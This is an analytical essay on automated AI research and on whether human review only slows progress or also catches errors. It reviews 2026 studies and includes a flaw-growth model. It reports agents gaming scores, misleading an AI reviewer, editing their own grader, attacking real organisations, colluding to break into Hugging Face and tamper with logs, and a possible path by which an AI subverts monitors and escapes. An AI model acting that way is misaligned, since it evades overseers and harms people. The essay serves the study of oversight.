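In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) made the score harder to game. They picked ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), that existing tests can measure in small open models. For each fault, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, write it up before seeing any results, train the model for about half an hour and submit it for scoring. People chose the tests and wrote the rules, and another copy of Claude enforced the rules by reading the code.

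The agents never saw the test questions. Their score combined three to five tests, and a method got zero unless it improved the result on every one. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the result on a further test that was hidden from the agents. When agents had only one test to work on, their gains did not carry over to others. People's choice of varied tests therefore affected whether the agents found real improvements.

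For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. It does show that many inexpensive attempts can beat experts' untested ideas. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the training hardware, and the researchers received $150 an hour.

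Another part of the study tested whether starting from human ideas helps. Thirty runs started from a researcher's idea and thirty from a direction the agents chose, and both groups reached similar scores. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. In the weak-to-strong study, however, starting directions made a clear difference. The newer agents may be better at choosing a direction themselves, or these faults may be easier to approach because so much has been published on them. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of the agents' methods were versions of one published technique. The result supports the pace-only view's third premise for one step, in which a human suggests where to start, although all the agents had read the same research literature.

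The study also had one AI system help build a slightly more capable one, on a small scale. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. The best dataset contained about 2,400 examples, and Anthropic describes it as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. But Sonnet 5 was working towards that same audit, while Anthropic's training must also address faults that the audit doesn't cover. The researchers did not test whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

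In the main experiments, 39 of the 1,601 methods involved cheating. Most were unchanged methods that an agent resubmitted in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight cases an agent tried to mislead the AI reviewer about a banned plan. The reported results include none of the cheating methods. However, Claude did all the detecting, so the count leaves out any cheating it missed.

### Choosing experiments better than experts

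People are expected to keep their advantage over AI longest in research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of it, the ability to design experiments and interpret results. One AI system chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while another, always Opus 4.8, wrote the code and ran the experiments. The 24 human experts used the same coding system and had the same limits of 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip and 120 hours in total. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, which were in areas such as selecting training data.

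The main measure is a compute multiplier:

multiplier = computing time the expert needs to reach a score / computing time the model needs to reach it

If the expert needs 20 hours and the model needs 10, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 against the best expert attempt on each task, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The model's attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. These results are stronger evidence than Anthropic's next-step test because every experiment the model chose was run.

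The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Recent models have therefore improved mostly by reaching good results sooner. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling trend into the AI Futures Model, the probability of a singularity driven by research taste alone rose from 51 to 88 per cent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that taste improves as fast in real AI research as it does on their tasks.

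Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks are easier to score than most real research, and they leave out the choice of problem. To see how much the score mattered, Jaffe and Sherburn hid it in four of the tasks and described the goal to the models only in general terms. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts had been able to see the score. Both models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what the hidden score might use, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data to test on, and those results often predicted the real score poorly.

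In a sample of 540 solutions by the models, none contained a component that was new to the research literature. The experts' solutions didn't either, so this doesn't show that people contributed something the models lacked. The experts were better at judging whether a result was real. The strongest of them first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

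### An agent that rewrites research agents

In the experiments so far, agents improved other models or solved separate research tasks. Weco, a company that develops AI research agents, instead had an agent improve the code of research agents themselves. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, AIDE², which Weco announced in July 2026. An editing agent proposes a change to a research agent's code. The changed agent then attempts a fixed set of AI research tasks on a fixed budget and is graded on data it can't see. The system keeps the change only if the grade beats the best so far.

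The system ran for eight days without human intervention and kept seven of the 99 changes it tried. The final agent did at least as well as one that Weco's staff had developed over two years, including on tests that the system had not used to select changes.

| Test | First agent | Final agent | Weco's human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade used to select changes | 0.703 | 0.778 | 0.749 |
| Programming contests | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
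| Machine learning contests | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| Machine learning research code | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Weather forecasting | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| False gains from gaming the score (lower is better) | 55% | 32% | 39% |

The last row comes from a separate test in which agents tried to speed up low-level chip code. A false gain is a speedup that appeared when the code ran alone but mostly vanished, or came with a crash, when the code ran inside a real training process. AIDE² never selected for honest results, yet the rate of false gains fell by more than a third. This is evidence against the idea that a loop without people must drift towards gaming its score, although nearly a third of the final agent's results were still false gains.

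The editing agent was Weco's human-built one throughout the eight days, so the word "recursive" in the title needs some qualification. The agents it improved never took over the editing, and the underlying AI models did not change. Srikanth and colleagues then tested whether an improved agent would be a better editor. They gave the job to the agent from halfway through the run and compared it with the human-built editor in three runs of 50 steps each. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782. The improved agent may have reached that level sooner, but three runs are too few to tell. AIDE² therefore hasn't met the Huxiu survey's condition for recursion. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey published in September, finds that some systems have met it in limited settings, but none has shown reliably accelerating improvement.

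In one of its changes, the final agent patched a task's scoring program to stop it from crashing on every test case when any one of them failed. Srikanth and colleagues examined the patch and describe it as a repair. But the agent had changed the program that graded its own work, and a harmful change could also raise the grade, so a higher grade alone doesn't show that a change is a repair.

Chance is another source of error. If a change gets a high grade by luck, the system keeps it and builds every later version on it. Srikanth and colleagues warn that one such mistake could derail the rest of the search.

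### What checking costs when nobody is waiting for a person

In the speed models, removing people also removes the time taken by human review. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, measured how much computation checking takes in loops that have no human reviewers. They ran six methods, five of which let an agent learn from experience as it worked through a series of software tasks, and counted the tokens each method used for improvement. In the three most elaborate methods, 75 to 94 per cent of those tokens were used for verification, which here means re-running the agent on earlier tasks to see whether a change had helped. In one case, re-testing old versions took 497 million tokens, while the new tasks took 182 million.

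So automating research does not remove the need to check it. If proposing and writing changes took no tokens, these three methods would still need at least three quarters of the tokens they now use for improvement. A company that replaced its reviewers with this kind of testing would save their time but need more computing power, which may also be scarce. The speed models could include this testing as an AI task with its own compute requirement. But using more tokens doesn't necessarily take more time, because many tests can run at once.

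The study also has a result that seems to favour dropping the checks. The simplest method keeps a short note of lessons from failed tasks and never tests whether a revised note is better than the old one. It was at least as accurate as the three elaborate methods in every setting and used about two thirds fewer tokens overall. On this evidence, less checking would be better, as a model that counts checking as pure delay implies.

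But the simple method still relied on a check that Zhang and colleagues counted as part of the tasks. After each task, a test written in advance determined whether the agent had succeeded, and the method used those verdicts to decide which failures to learn from. Another low-cost method relied on an AI system's own judgement of how each task had gone, and it did no better on average than an agent that learned nothing. This only weakly suggests that the outside verdict made the difference, because the two methods also differ in other ways. A bad note also does limited damage, since it affects only a few later tasks before the agent revises it, whereas a bad change to a new model's training could affect everything built on that model. The simple method's results show that much of the re-testing was not worth its cost on these tasks, but they don't show that a company could do without reliable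 verdicts.

### Who did which step

Agents did most steps in the development cycle, but the first and last rows of this table show where people were still involved.

| Step | Weak-to-strong study | Ten alignment failures | TasteVal | AIDE² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem and writing the score | People | People | People | People |
| Proposing changes | Agents, from directions set by people | Agents, with or without human ideas | AI | AI |
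| Running experiments | Agents | Agents | A second AI | AI |
| Choosing what to try next | Agents | Agents | AI | AI |
| Guarding against false gains | People closed loopholes | AI reviewers and a hidden test | AI auditor, with people confirming | Hidden data chosen by people |

Agents matched or beat people wherever they had a score to aim for, and in every case people had supplied the score. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) finds a similar pattern across the field, with fewer self-improvement loops in areas of research where results are harder to check (a correlation of −0.75). Researchers naturally start with problems that are easy to score, so the correlation doesn't show that loops would fail on problems that are harder to score.

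Much of this evidence can be used to defend the view that people only set the pace. Ideas and work plans from people added little or got in the way. Writing a score is also a small, one-time job compared with the research it makes possible. Jaffe and Sherburn spent about 30 hours designing each of their tasks, and any number of agents can then work on each task without waiting for a person. When the models had no score, they made their own, and the newer model did this better. If that improvement continues, writing scores may be another skill that AI systems lack only for a time.

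In these experiments, the choice of tests helped determine whether agents solved the problem or exploited a loophole, and whether their solutions worked elsewhere. This fits poorly with the view that human involvement only sets the pace, because a step that takes 30 hours would hardly matter if its only effect were delay.

The experiments also don't show what happens when AI systems write the score for their own work and nothing else corrects that score. TasteVal came closest. Its models made their own tests, but a hidden score written by people was still the final check on those tests. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found that models are also still worse than people at a related task, judging which research proposals are better.

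Keeping people's original score forever isn't a solution either. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that agents that improve against a fixed test slow down or stall once they have learned everything it can measure. Researchers at Cambridge and their collaborators have developed a method meant to overcome this limit, and Srikanth and colleagues mention other work in which the tests evolve along with the agents. People stay involved if they write each new test, but improvement can continue without them if AI systems write it. In that case, only a further check can show whether the agents are still improving in the way people intended.

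Some research may never have a good measure of success. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that making advanced AI safe involves many vague tasks whose results are hard to judge. Research on these tasks could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Human involvement in such tasks helps only if people can recognise errors that the agents miss.

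## The case that human steps correct errors as well as take time

The threshold view is about people who sometimes say no. A reviewer who approves every change only adds delay, so a company could drop that step and get the same models sooner. On this view, a human step can do four things besides take time: reject a bad change, notice that a measure no longer tracks its aim, bring in information from outside the loop, and stop the process. If nothing else does these jobs once people leave, each new model can inherit errors that people used to catch. Lermen (2026) argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that automated AI research therefore carries different kinds of risk from research by people, including failures that nobody can undo.

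### Four jobs besides taking time

Anthropic's engineers reject bad changes when they correct Claude, redirect it or take over partway through a task. They may have fewer bad changes to reject than they used to. According to Anthropic, many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026.

In the weak-to-strong experiment, people found the agents' tricks for raising their scores and saw that the measure no longer matched its aim. In another experiment, people noticed too late. Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026) describes how Google DeepMind researchers put a hundred AI agents into a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a way to get credit for proofs that proved nothing, and others copied it. Some agents reported the cheating, and one sent the organisers a technical report with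 a fix. The contest collapsed about half an hour after the first agent found the trick, before the organisers had read the complaints. So AI systems can also notice that a measure has failed, but here that didn't help because nobody who could change the rules was reading their reports.

Information from outside the loop matters because a model that learns mostly from earlier models' output can come to represent the world less accurately. Common cases dominate that output, so rare ones disappear first. A 2024 paper in *Nature* demonstrated this effect, known as model collapse. *Recursive Self-Improvement and the Problem of Drift*, on the engineering87 blog, illustrates it with a bell curve. Each round fits a new curve to 60 measurements drawn from the previous one. The usual fitting method reduces the variance, a measure of spread, to 59/60 of its previous value on average, so after 40 rounds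 the expected variance is about half of the original. If six of the 60 measurements in each round come from the original curve instead, the expected variance levels off at about 92 per cent of the original.

Outside information doesn't have to come from people. Chan and colleagues explain in their overview of intelligence explosions that in coding and mathematics, models can learn from whether their own attempts succeed. Progress in fields such as biology may depend on slower and more expensive feedback from the real world. But only users know whether a program is what they wanted, and it can pass every test without being so.

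In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was giving AI agents a cyber security challenge, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off, when its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). These agents weren't building a successor, but stopping them took the same two things it would take in AI development: someone with the authority to intervene, and a warning that didn't depend on the agents' own reports. In this case, the warning came from network traffic.

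The time these jobs take is a poor measure of their importance. Stopping a process may take a minute, and rejecting one faulty change may prevent months of wasted work that would have relied on it.

### How errors pass from one model to the next

A fault in the current model has many more ways to reach its successor when the model writes the successor's training data and tests than when people do. For example, if a model tends to sound more certain than it should, the training examples it writes will also sound too certain. When it grades the next model's answers, it may rate confident wrong answers above answers that express justified doubt.

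AISI points out in its primer of 30 November 2026 that each generation of AI systems shapes its successor more when AI systems do more of the work. It also warns that faster progress could outpace people's ability to measure what AI systems can do, assess the risks and test safety measures. These effects make each other worse, because faults have more ways to spread and people have less time to find them.

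In the darker version of Anthropic's third scenario, misalignment compounds in this way as AI systems build their own successors. People are still involved, but they mostly oversee and verify the work of a growing "virtual lab" run by AI systems. The scenario therefore depends on whether people can still find faults when they no longer do the research themselves.

Chan and colleagues consider the possibility that a misaligned system deliberately "poisons" the development of its successors. This would be harder to catch than a fault that spreads by accident, because the system could hide the sabotage where reviewers rarely look.

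Faults also spread more easily when they are hard to measure. A loop that keeps whatever raises a coding score will keep a change that improves coding and slightly reduces honesty, unless something also measures honesty. Lermen argues that this difference in how easily properties can be measured exists throughout AI research. Tests can show whether code runs, but researchers struggle even to define some of the properties they want from a safe system, such as willingness to accept correction. Automation may therefore speed up work on capabilities much more than on alignment.

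*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a related decline in a population of AI systems. People first keep the population aligned by penalising the deployment of misaligned systems. Once the penalties end, the types that grow fastest spread. If alignment still slows growth but no longer brings any advantage, aligned types become less common on average, and this happens faster when more AI generations fit into one human generation. People can reverse this later by favouring aligned systems again, but the longer they wait, the longer the recovery can take.

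### An illustration of flaw growth

A simple formula shows when errors would compound. Let x be the number of flaws in the current model, k the number of flaws that each of them would cause in the next model without any checking, u the number of new flaws that arise in each generation, and q the share of all these flaws that checking catches. Then

flaws in the next generation = (1 − q)(kx + u)

The numbers in this illustration are invented. The first model has 10 flaws, each generation adds 10 new ones, and k is 1.5.

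| Share of flaws caught (q) | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Stays at 1.2 |
| 50% | 12.5 | 18 | 19 | 20 | Stays at 20 |
| 40% | 15 | 30 | 43 | 54 | Levels off at 60 |
| One third | 17 | 43 | 77 | 143 | Grows by the same amount each time |
| 20% | 20 | 84 | 270 | 1,877 | Grows faster and faster |
| 0% | 25 | 208 | 1,710 | 99,738 | Grows faster and faster |

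Catching half of the flaws keeps their number at or below 2u, which is 20 here. Catching a fifth lets them multiply without limit, because each flaw still leaves 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 flaws in the next model. The dividing line is q = 1/3, where each flaw leaves exactly one. For any k above 1, the line is at

q = 1 − 1/k

so checking has to catch half of the flaws if k is 2, and two thirds if k is 3.

As the threshold view predicts, there is a threshold, but it depends on how good the checking is, not on whether a person is present. How much a human step matters therefore depends on how well a company's AI checkers perform. Suppose AI checkers catch 30 per cent of flaws and people catch 20 per cent of the rest. Together they catch 44 per cent, and the number of flaws levels off at 35. If the people leave, the share caught, q, falls to 30 per cent and flaws grow without limit. But if the AI checkers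 catch 60 per cent on their own, removing the same people raises the long-run number of flaws only from about 6 to 10.

The formula counts generations, so it leaves out the effect of speed. In the earlier illustration of shrinking research cycles, the tenth generation arrived after about 28 months with people and 18 months without them. At q = 20 per cent, removing people would therefore bring a company to 270 flaws ten months sooner, even if those people had never caught a flaw.

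The argument depends heavily on k, which nobody has measured for real AI development. If k were 0.8, flaws would level off at 50 without any checking. k could be that low if new training removes most inherited faults, or if more capable models make fewer mistakes. In the AIDE² experiment, for example, false gains became rarer over the run, although the same human-built agent made all the changes. But k could be well above 1 for a flaw in a test, because one bad test can let many faulty changes through. The formula also counts every flaw equally, even though one serious flaw may matter more than a thousand small ones.

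### The oversight gap

To catch flaws, a company needs people or tools that can find them, and it has to put those people or tools to use. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of AI research as understanding the process and using that understanding to control it, for example by reviewing AI-written work for errors. Oversight demand is how much oversight the research needs, and oversight capacity is the expertise, staff time and tools available for it. The oversight gap is demand minus the oversight actually achieved. Achieved oversight can be less than capacity because a company may skip checks to save money or through negligence.

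Automation can change the gap in both directions:

| | Ways to narrow the gap | Ways to widen the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight demand | Capable AI systems may make fewer errors than people | AI systems may make more errors than people, and they produce more work to review. Faster progress also raises the stakes of each decision |
| Oversight capacity and oversight achieved | People have more time to check, AI systems leave detailed records, and AI tools can monitor them continuously | Results may be harder to understand. Companies may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose their hands-on knowledge or check carelessly under time pressure |

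The number of unreviewed changes can grow even as people review more. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a week that need careful review, and its staff review 800. Automation then raises the number of changes to 8,000, and AI tools help the staff review 4,000. They now review five times as many changes, but the number left unreviewed each week has grown from 200 to 4,000.

Lermen estimates that 10,000 AI agents, each producing 1,000 tokens a second, would write about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand researchers reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would get through about 100 million words a day, or one ten-thousandth of that output. If the number of agents grows with the world's AI computing power, the share would fall to about a millionth after four years.

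The comparison overstates the problem in one respect, because nobody needs to read everything. The head of a human laboratory doesn't read every note its staff write, and a random sample of a few hundred results can give a good estimate of how common an error is. But sampling is a poor way to find a rare, serious fault. Someone who reads one result in 10,000 has a one in 10,000 chance of seeing a particular act of sabotage. To find such faults more reliably, people need summaries or alerts that show them where to look, and AI systems would have to produce most of these.

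Some of the measures that Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose would help estimate q. A company could copy its working environment, instruct an AI system to sabotage research there, and count how many attempts the company's checks catch. This would show how well the checks work against sabotage, but not how often AI systems would attempt it without instructions.

A company could also compare defect rates in past AI-written work that received different levels of human oversight. This comes close to a direct test of the pace-only view. If closely reviewed work had as many defects as similar work that people approved with little scrutiny, the close review would only have taken time. The comparison has to be between similar work because people probably look hardest at the riskiest changes. Assigning the level of review at random would solve this problem.

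### AI systems as the checkers

Defenders of the pace-only view can accept all of this and reply that AI systems could do the checking. AI systems already do much of it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one leading AI agent to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. AI checkers don't get tired and can read far more than people can. If they catch a large enough share of flaws, the illustration gives no reason to keep a person in the loop.

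The main difficulty is that AI checkers may share the faults of what they check. Two reviewers who each catch half of all flaws will together catch three quarters if their mistakes are unrelated, but only half if they miss the same flaws. A checker built from the same model as the author, or trained on similar data, may accept the same wrong answer. At Anthropic, Claude reviews code that Claude mostly wrote. The company reports that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, but people had written that code. The result shows that Claude can find mistakes that people missed, as expected of a checker that tends to miss different mistakes than people do, but it doesn't show how well Claude finds its own mistakes.

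Shared faults also make an average success rate misleading. If the AI checkers in the earlier illustration catch every flaw except one kind, which makes up 5 per cent of the flaws in the first model and of the new ones in each generation, they catch 95 per cent of all flaws at first. But if each hidden flaw leads to 1.5 hidden flaws in the next generation, there will be about 85 of them after ten generations and nearly 5,000 after twenty. Extra copies of the same checker would make no difference. A person who caught only 40 per cent of the hidden flaws, and nothing else, would keep the number of hidden flaws at or below 3. Adding a weaker checker that catches some of the flaws the others miss can therefore help more than adding a stronger one that misses them too.

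That different checker could be a person, but it could also be a model with different training, a mathematical proof or a physical measurement. People also share blind spots, and AI systems may have learned some of these from human writing. The argument from shared faults therefore supports using several different kinds of checker, of which people are one.

Separate AI agents can also act less independently than their developers intend. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in 2026 in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. If checkers can cooperate with the systems they check, adding more of them may not help, and altered records would mislead people too.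 At DeepMind's simulated conference, by contrast, some agents reported the others' cheating. Since copies act alike only some of the time, a company that relies on them has to know when they will.

A more basic problem, Lermen argues, is that an automated checker must itself be reliable and aligned, which is what the research is supposed to achieve. If that research is harder to automate than capabilities research, good checkers may arrive after the systems that need checking. One way around this is to start with a checker that people have tested thoroughly, use it on a slightly more capable system, and repeat the process. But each round relies on the one before, so a fault that the first check misses could affect all the later ones.

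*Recursive Self-Improvement and the Problem of Drift* describes a related result from mathematical logic. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied an agent that builds a successor only if it can prove that the successor will act safely. If both agents reason within the same formal system, Löb's theorem prevents the first from proving in general that whatever the second proves is true. Researchers have found partial workarounds. The result's relevance to neural networks is disputed, because they don't choose their actions by formal proof.

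### People who are present but barely check

Another objection is that a company can lose effective oversight long before it reaches full autonomy. Lermen points out that people who watch a competent automated process tend to stop paying attention. They check less after a few rounds go well, and research is already hard to spot-check. People may also lose the knowledge they need to check it. One Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

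AI systems are quickly taking on more work with little supervision. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI systems completed 26 per cent of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. This shows that a company can change how closely people follow the work much faster than it changes the number of people it employs, though it doesn't show how carefully people examined the results afterwards.

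The objection is right, but it supports a different version of the threshold view, not the pace-only view. In the illustration, q could drift from 50 per cent to 30 per cent while every reviewer kept their job. Flaws would start to grow without limit even though no one had announced full autonomy. Scribner (2026) draws a similar distinction for a general audience in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, arguing that the threshold of self-improvement isn't dangerous by itself, but that a lack of human control combined with rogue agents would be.

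The objection also counts against requiring "a human in the loop" as a safeguard in itself. A reviewer who approves everything may do harm if colleagues check less carefully because they believe the reviewer has already checked the work.

### A veto from outside the loop

People might also control the loop from outside it, by letting AI systems do all the research but deciding whether each new model gets more computing power or goes into use. Chan and colleagues suggest several policies of this kind, including a speed limit on the growth of AI capabilities and the option to shut down high-stakes experiments. AISI's security team stopped the incident from outside the test, without reviewing each of the agents' steps.

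This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only people inside the research process can correct it. But people with a veto have to know when to use it. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, given to a US Senate subcommittee, Kokotajlo (2026) compared people in an automated AI company to the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AI systems. The board would depend on explanations written by those systems, while events moved faster and faster. Real boards face the same problem, but they can hire outside auditors who don't report to management.

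A veto is therefore most useful when it comes with evidence that the AI systems don't control, such as the network traffic in AISI's case. Lermen describes what could happen without such evidence. A misaligned system takes over the monitoring tools, which then show capabilities growing more slowly and alignment improving faster than they really are. People could still switch off the data centre, but they see no reason to. If the system then copies itself to rented computers elsewhere, switching off the data centre no longer stops it. Lermen presents this as a possible path, not a forecast, and the later stages require abilities that current models lack.

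A veto also becomes harder to use the later it comes. If a new generation arrives every two weeks and a fault takes ten weeks to appear, five later generations will exist by the time anyone considers a veto. The company would have to discard those five along with the faulty one, and the more it had gained from them, the more reluctant it would be. If the loop had to pause at regular checkpoints until people had tested each generation, they could reject one model instead of six. But that puts a human step back into the loop, and it works only if the tests can catch the fault.

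### Slower progress as a safeguard

Human steps might also make AI development safer simply because they are slow, which gives researchers more time to notice faults and governments more time to respond. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI finds that recent progress has already outpaced several practices used to manage risk and oversee leading AI systems. Chan and colleagues point out that some defences depend on work that AI can't speed up much. For example, AI might help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make and administer each vaccine dose.

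Extra time helps with faults inside the loop only if somebody uses it to look for them. In the illustration, a company that catches 20 per cent of flaws has 270 of them in its tenth generation, whether a generation takes a month or a year. But if each generation takes a year, researchers have ten years instead of ten months to develop better tests. If these raise the share caught to 50 per cent, the number of flaws falls back towards 20. So even the delay that human steps cause makes the loop safer here only by allowing better error correction.

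If people provide only time, a company could get the same delay by automating every step and waiting a month between generations, or by accepting a legal speed limit. This would be better than having reviewers approve changes without reading them, because everyone would know the changes were unchecked, and the reviewers could spend the month testing the new model. But the delay would be easy to abandon under pressure from competitors. Anthropic thinks more time to deal with the technology would probably be good, but warns that everyone could be less safe if a slowdown only lets the least cautious developers catch up.

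## Evidence on how well people and AI systems check AI-made research

In the flaw-growth illustration, the outcome depended on the share of flaws that checking catches. We lack good measurements of that share, but several studies from 2026 provide some evidence about it, and about whether oversight weakens gradually as AI systems produce more work or only when the last people leave.

### Review time per line of code

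The pressure is clearest in code review. Once Claude's code is as good as people's, Anthropic expects people to stop writing code and only review it. Review is already a bottleneck there, and staff have far more new ideas, tools and simulations than they can pursue. The pressure is also growing outside AI companies. GitHub, the site where programmers store most of the world's software, received about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in all of 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, about 14 times the 2025 rate.

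Anthropic's engineers now merge 8 times as much code each as in 2024. If they spend the same total time on review, each line gets an eighth of the time it used to get. They can avoid this by spending more time on review or by leaving some of the code to AI reviewers. If they spend m times as long on review and leave a share d of the code to AI, each line that people still read gets

m / (8 × (1 − d))

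times as much attention as before.

| Share of code that only AI reviews (d) | Time per line people read, with the same review time | Time per line people read, with four times the review time |
|---|---|---|
| None | One eighth | Half |
| 50% | A quarter | Unchanged |
| 75% | Half | Double |
| 87.5% | Unchanged | Four times |

Engineers who used to spend a fifth of their day on review can increase that time at most fivefold. Even if they did nothing else, each line would get only five eighths of its former review time, and they would have to make up the rest by reading faster or delegating. Anthropic gives no figures for m or d, so outsiders can't tell which of these its engineers do.

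This arithmetic describes a gradual decline, but a company whose engineers stop reading code altogether also loses a way to measure how well its AI reviewers work. As long as the engineers carefully read a random eighth of the code, the company can estimate how many errors the AI reviewers miss in the other seven eighths.

People can read less code without weakening oversight. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues draw an analogy with higher-level programming languages, which let developers write more complex software that still does roughly what they intended. Programmers rarely read the machine code that a compiler makes from their programs, because compiler bugs are rare. If AI-written code became as dependable, dropping human review would save time and lose little, as the pace-only view predicts. But a compiler only translates what a programmer has specified, while an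 AI agent with a loosely worded goal also decides what the program should do, so a reviewer has to check that decision too.

There is little data on how often human reviewers miss errors introduced by AI, whether or not their workload is heavy. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies start by recording what is easy to track, such as how researchers divide their time, which high-stakes decisions involve AI and what AI systems have permission to do. Comparing defect rates in past work would be more informative, but it would take more effort than any other oversight measure they propose.

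### What catching a third of the bugs means

Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that it would have caught about a third of them. All of these bugs had got past the checks in use at the time, so the test can't show what would happen if Claude replaced the human reviewers.

Suppose programmers introduce 100 serious bugs and human reviewers catch 80. The other 20 cause incidents, and Claude would have caught about 7 of those. If Claude replaced the human reviewers, about 13 of the 20 would still get through, along with any of the 80 that the humans caught but Claude missed.

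| Share Claude catches of the 80 bugs that people catch | Bugs that get through with Claude alone | With people alone | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 67 | 20 | 13 |
| 80% | 29 | 20 | 13 |
| 92% | 20 | 20 | 13 |
| 95% | 17 | 20 | 13 |

The same test result could therefore come from a company that would do much worse without its human reviewers or from one that would do slightly better without them. Anthropic could find out which kind it is by running Claude on changes that human reviewers have sent back. It would also need to count false alarms, because a reviewer that objected to every change would catch every bug but leave people with just as much to read.

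In every row, people and Claude together let through fewer bugs than either does alone. This favours the threshold view as long as people catch some bugs that Claude misses, though the benefit shrinks as Claude improves. When Claude catches 95 per cent of bugs, people prevent only 4 more out of 100, and a company might decide that those 4 don't justify the delay.

### Judging which research is worth doing

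People eventually notice a bug when a program fails, but they may never notice a poor choice of research project, because nobody sees what the team would have found by working on something else. Baig and colleagues therefore tested AI systems against the judgement of experienced people. For their benchmark, TASTE, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Each proposal went to four of them, who scored it alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

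The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. The AI model has to pick the proposal that this researcher preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60 per cent of the time. Other researchers, who had not taken part in the discussion, agreed with the first researcher's preference an estimated 77 per cent of the time.

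All the other models scored within the range expected from guessing, which is roughly 40 to 60 per cent for 92 independent pairs. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*), two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

Each proposal answers a question, such as how to anticipate attacks that a safety test doesn't cover. Some of the models' errors arose because they often focused on how well a proposal answered its question, although they saw the same instructions as the researchers not to do this. Fable 5 was right on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Models also changed their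 estimated probabilities by up to 25 points when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order. Developers may be able to fix faults like these, so the gap between 60 and 77 per cent may not last.

The results for people are worse than the 77 per cent suggests, because that figure covers only cases where a researcher had a clear preference. Researchers agreed with each other only 53 per cent of the time, barely above chance, when judgements at all confidence levels were counted before any discussion. Agreement was clearly above chance, at 68 per cent, only for judgements that researchers had discussed and felt strongly confident about.

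The reviewers had about six minutes to read and score each proposal alone and another four to discuss it. In 17 per cent of the disagreements, one reviewer had misread the proposal. In 23 per cent, the reviewers had different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. More reading time can prevent misreading, but it won't settle disagreements about questions nobody has tested yet.

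So a busy reviewer who judges proposals alone and is unsure about them may add little beyond delay, as the pace-only view holds. People did better when they had time to discuss the proposals with each other and could say when they were confident. Both are hard to maintain when AI systems produce more proposals than people can read, so a gradual loss of human judgement is plausible, although the study didn't vary the researchers' workload.

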